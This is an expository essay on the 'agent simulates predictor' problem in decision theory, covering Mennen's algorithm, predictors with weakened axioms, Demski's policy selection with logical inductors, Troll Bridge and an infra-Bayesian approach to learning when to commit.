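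The predictor can't simulate the agent in full, because it would have to simulate the agent simulating it, which takes more computation than it has available. Mennen suggested that if the predictor can verify or assume that the agent will simulate it correctly, it can skip that stage and simulate how the agent handles the decrypted problem.

But the agent in this shortened simulation doesn't have the result of the real agent's work. The prediction is reliable only if the real agent chooses as though it didn't have that result either. Mennen suggested that the agent might use the simulation to decrypt the rules but not to model the predictor. It would then estimate *p* and *q* as if the prediction were still unknown, and one-box.

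Drescher asked on what principle the agent would set aside conclusions it had already reached, and Mennen said he had no good answer. An agent that always ignored the simulation would do badly in other problems. Suppose the decrypted rules offered $1,000,000 for naming the last decimal digit of the key. An agent that ignored what it had computed would have to guess, and would win $100,000 on average. The agent therefore needs a way to tell when it is better to ignore its conclusions, but after decryption, ignoring the prediction in ASP looks like it would lose $1,000.

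A program can still win Drescher's variant by decrypting the rules and then taking one box whenever they describe a Newcomb problem, so the failure counts against Mennen's algorithm even as a minimal one. The algorithm explains why an agent should stop thinking before it knows the prediction, but not why it should one-box afterwards. To justify that, the agent would need to decide, before running the simulation, on a rule for using it, an approach called policy selection. The rule would have to cover every problem that the decryption might reveal.

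## Can the agent decide early and still know that the predictor is right?

Mennen's agent can commit early, but doubts about the predictor's axioms may then lead it to take both boxes. In December 2017 Mennen suggested a way for the predictor to remove those doubts.

### A predictor with weaker axioms

Suppose one program, A1, reasons in a sound theory T1, and another, A2, reasons in a theory T2 that T1 proves sound. A1 has the stronger theory, so A2 has no general reason to trust A1's conclusions. To let A2 rely on its conclusions, A1 can restrict itself to a weaker theory T3 that T2 proves sound. A2 also has to know about the restriction, which it can learn by simulating A1's decision to adopt it, provided A1 makes that decision early enough in its run.

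In ASP, A1 is the predictor and A2 is the agent. In LaVictoire's version, T1 is ZFC and T2 is PA. T3 could be PA with its induction axioms limited to statements of a fixed complexity, since PA can prove this weaker theory sound. The predictor loses little from the restriction, because it needs hardly any logic to run a program and conclude that the program will give the same output next time.

Mennen assumes that the predictor wants the agent to one-box. Suppose the predictor adopts T3 after 1,000 steps. If simulating one step takes ten, as before, the agent can confirm this in 10,000 steps. It spends another 10,000 concluding that the prediction will be right, then commits to one-boxing. The predictor simulates those 20,000 steps in 200,000, well within its budget of 1 million, and fills the box. The simulations don't loop, because the agent simulates only the predictor's first 1,000 steps,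 which come before the predictor starts simulating the agent.

This also refutes the argument from bad axioms. An agent that trusts its own theory knows that T3 is consistent, so it can't treat two-boxing as evidence that T3 is inconsistent. But in Drescher's statement of ASP, the predictor has no motive to help.

Mennen applied the same idea to a weak point of his algorithm, the agent's need to trust its own past and future reasoning. Level 0 is a basic theory such as PA, and each higher level adds axioms stating that all the levels below it are sound. The agent starts at a high level and moves down at every step, so it can always prove that its successor will reason soundly. It labels each result it stores with the level it used to check it. A later version can accept the result without checking it again if the label is below its own level.

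The agent must eventually run out of levels, but the levels can include infinite ordinals, which continue the counting sequence past all the finite numbers. From the first infinite level, the agent can drop to level 1,000 or level 1 trillion, so it can put off deciding how many steps it will need.

A reader welcomed the proposal as exactly what ASP had needed, but asked how an agent would know when to restrict itself. The agent may not easily be able to tell that a weaker reasoner depends on it. In ASP this is manageable if the two programs can read each other's code. In other problems, a program might have to restrict itself just in case, and give up some of its best conclusions without gaining anything.

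### Is it fair to expect the agent to win?

If the predictor keeps its strong axioms, the agent may still one-box because it thinks they are probably sound. Mennen called the problem "somewhat unfair" when the agent wrongly doubts a sound predictor, because we are then asking for good results from an agent with false beliefs.

But an agent can sometimes win without trusting the predictor. A comment under *Predictable Exploration*, a forum post on how an agent can learn the effects of being predictable, describes an Omega that fills the box only if it proves that the agent one-boxes. Omega's axioms are PA plus the statement that PA is consistent. An agent that uses only PA can't prove those axioms sound, but it can prove that if it stops early and one-boxes, a record of its run gives Omega a short proof that it one-boxes. If the agent two-boxes because it doubts Omega, it gives up a million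 dollars that it could have proved was available, which looks like a defect in the agent.

Slepnev, who had listed ASP among the open problems for UDT, also thought it significant that a human can win here when UDT can't. Another participant in that discussion defended UDT, arguing that the problem merely stipulates a predictor that leaves the box empty, so the predictor might as well be a rock. About thirteen years later, a commenter rejected the comparison, replying that the predictor leaves the box empty because it has worked out how a UDT agent will respond to the simulation. A different kind of agent could therefore get a different prediction, according to the commenter, who still considered ASP an open problem.

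Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, call a problem fair if success depends only on the agent's rationality, and unfair if it punishes an agent for the details of how it thinks. By that standard ASP seems unfair, because two agents can both choose one box and get different payoffs if the predictor can't follow the longer reasoning of one of them. However, an agent can choose when to stop thinking. If we count when it decides as part of its behaviour, we can reasonably ask for an agent that chooses the time well.

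### Why an agent that needs proof may have no moment to commit

An agent that always stopped early would win ASP but do badly on problems where thinking longer helps. So we want an agent that compares stopping now with continuing. The comment under *Predictable Exploration* argues that an agent relying on proofs will probably never be able to make this comparison correctly.

The agent would have to prove that Omega can still foresee its action if it acts now, which is true only early in the run. At that point, it would also have to prove that Omega won't reach a false conclusion in the time it has. Without this second proof, the agent can't rule out that Omega will wrongly expect it to one-box, in which case the agent could wait, take both boxes and get $1,001,000.

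PA can check a limited search by going through it, but this takes the agent so long that the predictor can no longer follow its computation. A bounded form of Löb's theorem, which takes the lengths of proofs into account, suggests that there is no shortcut. Roughly, suppose PA has a short proof that if S has a PA proof of up to some much greater length, then S is true. Then PA can prove S within that length. If PA had short proofs of this implication for every S, it would prove false statements as well as true ones. Omega's axioms are stronger than PA, so it is at least as hard to show in PA that what they prove is true.

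The comment concludes that a suitable moment is very unlikely to exist, but doesn't prove it. Mennen's restricted predictor avoids this difficulty. PA's proof that T3 is sound doesn't get longer as the predictor's search does, so the agent can verify the predictor while it is still early.

Mennen's algorithm can work without a proof of either fact, as long as *p*, the probability of a full box given one-boxing, exceeds *q*, the probability given two-boxing, by enough to make one-boxing clearly better. According to the same comment, an agent with a logical inductor should have a suitable window, since an inductor can learn to trust a stronger theory without proving it sound. This answers the argument from bounded Löb but not the argument from bad axioms, because bad axioms can raise *q* even for an agent that trusts the predictor almost completely.

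### Choosing a policy early and an action late

A learning agent could try to correct *q* by sometimes taking both boxes to see what happens. The usual method is to act at random on a small share of occasions. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* explains why this fails in a Newcomb-like problem where the predictor has the same information as the agent.

Suppose an agent one-boxes, except that it two-boxes at random about one time in a hundred. The predictor can't tell when that will happen, so it fills the box, and the random two-boxing pays $1,001,000. The agent learns that two-boxing pays $1,000 more and switches to it. The predictor learns to expect two-boxing and starts leaving the box empty, but the agent estimates payoffs as if this change were independent of its own choices.

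*Predictable Exploration* therefore proposes experiments that the predictor can foresee. The agent runs its logical inductor for a short time and uses that early state to decide when to experiment, so a predictor with more time can work out the decision. The early state contains little information, so the agent uses it to choose a policy instead of an action. The policy can use whatever the inductor learns later.

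Abram Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, developed this into a general procedure. The agent has time to run its inductor for *n* steps, but it first runs it for only *f*(*n*) steps, where *f*(*n*) is much smaller than *n*. It then chooses the policy *p* with the highest value of

E[U | policy = *p*],

using the probabilities available at that stage. Each policy is a program that takes the inductor's state after *n* steps and returns an action. Occasionally the agent picks a policy as an experiment instead, in a way that the inductor can't foresee at *f*(*n*) but a longer computation can.

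In ASP, the predictor has time for *g*(*n*) steps, fewer than *n* but many more than *f*(*n*). It doesn't need stronger axioms, because an inductor with enough time learns to trust stronger theories. LaVictoire treated differences in computing power and axioms separately, but here they become a single difference in running time.

After *f*(*n*) steps, the agent doesn't know the prediction, but it can have learned that the prediction depends on its policy. Always one-boxing is then worth about $1,000,000. Simulating the predictor and taking whatever pays more is worth about $1,000, because the predictor can simulate the agent choosing that policy and see that it leads to two-boxing. The agent therefore chooses to always one-box. The predictor works this out and fills the box, and the agent still one-boxes after it later simulates the predictor.

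The best policy depends on the predictor's rule. If the predictor fills the box whenever it gives one-boxing a probability of at least 0.95, the agent does best to one-box with a probability just above 0.95, which earns it almost $1,000,050 on average. If the predictor instead puts in $1,000,000 multiplied by the probability it gives to one-boxing, the agent should always one-box, because each percentage point of two-boxing costs $10,000 and gains only $10.

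The experiments also help with the argument from bad axioms. Suppose they make the agent two-box once in every 200 rounds, and the agent gives inconsistent axioms a probability of one in a million. If the agent two-boxes, the reason is then at least 5,000 times as likely to be an experiment as bad axioms, so *q* stays low. In effect, the experiments give the agent the self-doubt that Mennen's algorithm needed. Each experiment costs the agent $999,000, which averages about $5,000 per round.

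The exact problem's description may be too long for the inductor to have beliefs about it after *f*(*n*) steps. Demski instead has the early stage choose a policy for an unspecified problem of about the right size, and the policy specifies how to respond to the details. Drescher's encrypted variant requires this kind of policy, but the inductor would still need sensible beliefs about which problems the decryption might reveal.

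### How early is early enough?

Suppose again that the agent has 1 billion steps and the predictor 1 million, and that simulating one step takes ten steps. The table compares three choices of *f*. Demski gives log *n* as an example, *Predictable Exploration* also mentions *n*/2, and the square root is there for comparison.

| *f*(*n*) | Steps before the agent chooses | Steps the predictor needs |
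|---|---|---|
| log₂ *n* | 30 | 300 |
| √*n* | 31,600 | 316,000 |
| *n*/2 | 500 million | 5 billion |

The inductor would know almost nothing after 30 steps, and the predictor could no longer follow its computation after 500 million. The square root works with these budgets but might not work with others. Demski called policy selection a "dirty trick" because it offers no principle for choosing *f*. His results describe what happens as *n* grows without limit, so they don't determine how long a particular agent should wait.

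In the comments on the post, Stuart Armstrong suggested looking for problems like ASP at the start and deciding as soon as one appears. Demski replied that the inductor's initial beliefs wouldn't be good enough to recognise such problems. Mennen's algorithm faces a similar risk, because an engine whose beliefs are still poor can mistakenly give one action a clear lead.

Richard Ngo proposed an extra stage, in which the inductor's state after *f*(*f*(*n*)) steps decides how to use its state after *f*(*n*) steps. Martín Soto replied that extra stages give more protection against learning too much, but give control to an even more ignorant first stage. It remains unclear how fast *f* should grow.

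Soto argued that no general solution is possible. To choose the right moment to decide, an agent must know which information it should use and which it should ignore. It can find this out by thinking for a long time, but by then it has learned the information it should ignore. Otherwise it has to be lucky in its starting beliefs.

Suppose *f* makes the agent choose after 10,000 steps. A predictor with a budget of 50,000 steps can simulate only the agent's first 5,000, so it never reaches the choice. Another predictor has a budget of 1 million steps but is so complicated that the agent needs 20,000 steps to recognise that the prediction depends on its policy, so the agent chooses before it recognises this. Changing *f* to suit one predictor makes it less suitable for the other. The agent also cannot compute everything first and then decide what to ignore, because that decision would depend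 on everything it had computed.

This argument seems to show that no rule works well on every possible problem, but a rule could still work well on the problems an agent is likely to meet. Soto agreed that some choices of *f* may do better in practice.

Demski thinks every growing *f* eventually fails in another problem, called Troll Bridge. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 5 for not crossing. If it crosses as part of an experiment, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0.

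Suppose that after *f*(*n*) steps the inductor has a proof that crossing yields 0. The agent then chooses a policy of not crossing, so it crosses only as an experiment, and in that case the troll blows up the bridge. So if there is a proof that crossing yields 0, crossing does yield 0. By Löb's theorem, it is then provable that crossing yields 0. The agent eventually finds the proof and stops crossing except in experiments, though this happens later if *f* grows more slowly.

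Demski had not checked the argument in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted that it works. If the argument does work, using probabilities doesn't fully protect an agent from Löb's theorem. It doesn't carry over to ASP, because the predictor can foresee when the agent will one-box as an experiment and can fill the box accordingly, so a proof that one-boxing yields nothing would not be self-fulfilling.

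### Testing each piece of information

Demski and colleagues returned to the question of timing in 2025. They call the starting beliefs of an agent that is uncertain about mathematics "terrible", because a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. They want an agent that ignores what it has learned only when it has a good reason to. Their suggestion starts from the formula

E[U | policy] = Σ P(*o* | policy) × E[U | policy, *o*],

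where the sum runs over everything the agent might observe. The agent can safely update on an observation if its choice of action there has almost no effect on the probabilities of the observations or on the payoffs in the other cases.

The test gives a sensible answer in ASP if we treat the result of the simulation as an observation. With the earlier figures, changing the policy from one-boxing to two-boxing lowers the probability of a full box from 0.95 to 0.05, so the agent should not update on what it finds. If a coin toss decides whether the box is full, the policy doesn't affect its contents, and the agent can look and take both boxes. A test like this could replace a fixed *f*.

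Demski and colleagues don't yet know how to build an agent that reasons this way. One difficulty is defining what counts as an observation when the agent learns by thinking. They propose using the agent's complete set of beliefs, but a statement listing all those beliefs is too long for a logical inductor to assign a probability to. They describe Sam Eisenstat's modified inductor, which solves the length problem, and conjecture that further conditions would solve the remaining ones.

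### Learning to stay predictable

Another approach uses infra-Bayesianism to let the agent learn from experience when to stop thinking. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory, associated with Vanessa Kosoy, about learning in environments too complicated for the agent to model fully. A proponent applied it to a repeated version of ASP, in which the agent has a small reasoning core that can call on a much more powerful computer. In each round, the predictor briefly analyses the agent's state and fills the box only if it can confirm that the agent will one-box. The agent learns that it earns more when it doesn't use the powerful computer, because the predictor can then predict it more easily.

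The core has to be weak enough for the predictor to analyse. The proponent thought some such condition was unavoidable, because a predictor too weak to analyse even the core hardly counts as a predictor.

Another participant objected to the focus on repeated games, because part of UDT's appeal was that it recommended one-boxing in a game played only once. One possible answer, from an earlier discussion, is that the agent could spend the first part of its thinking time on smaller practice problems, each with its own predictor, and learn from them that committing early leads to better results. It would then need no previous rounds of the real game. But the practice takes time, and if the agent learns this too late for the predictor to follow its reasoning, taking both boxes is probably the best it can do.
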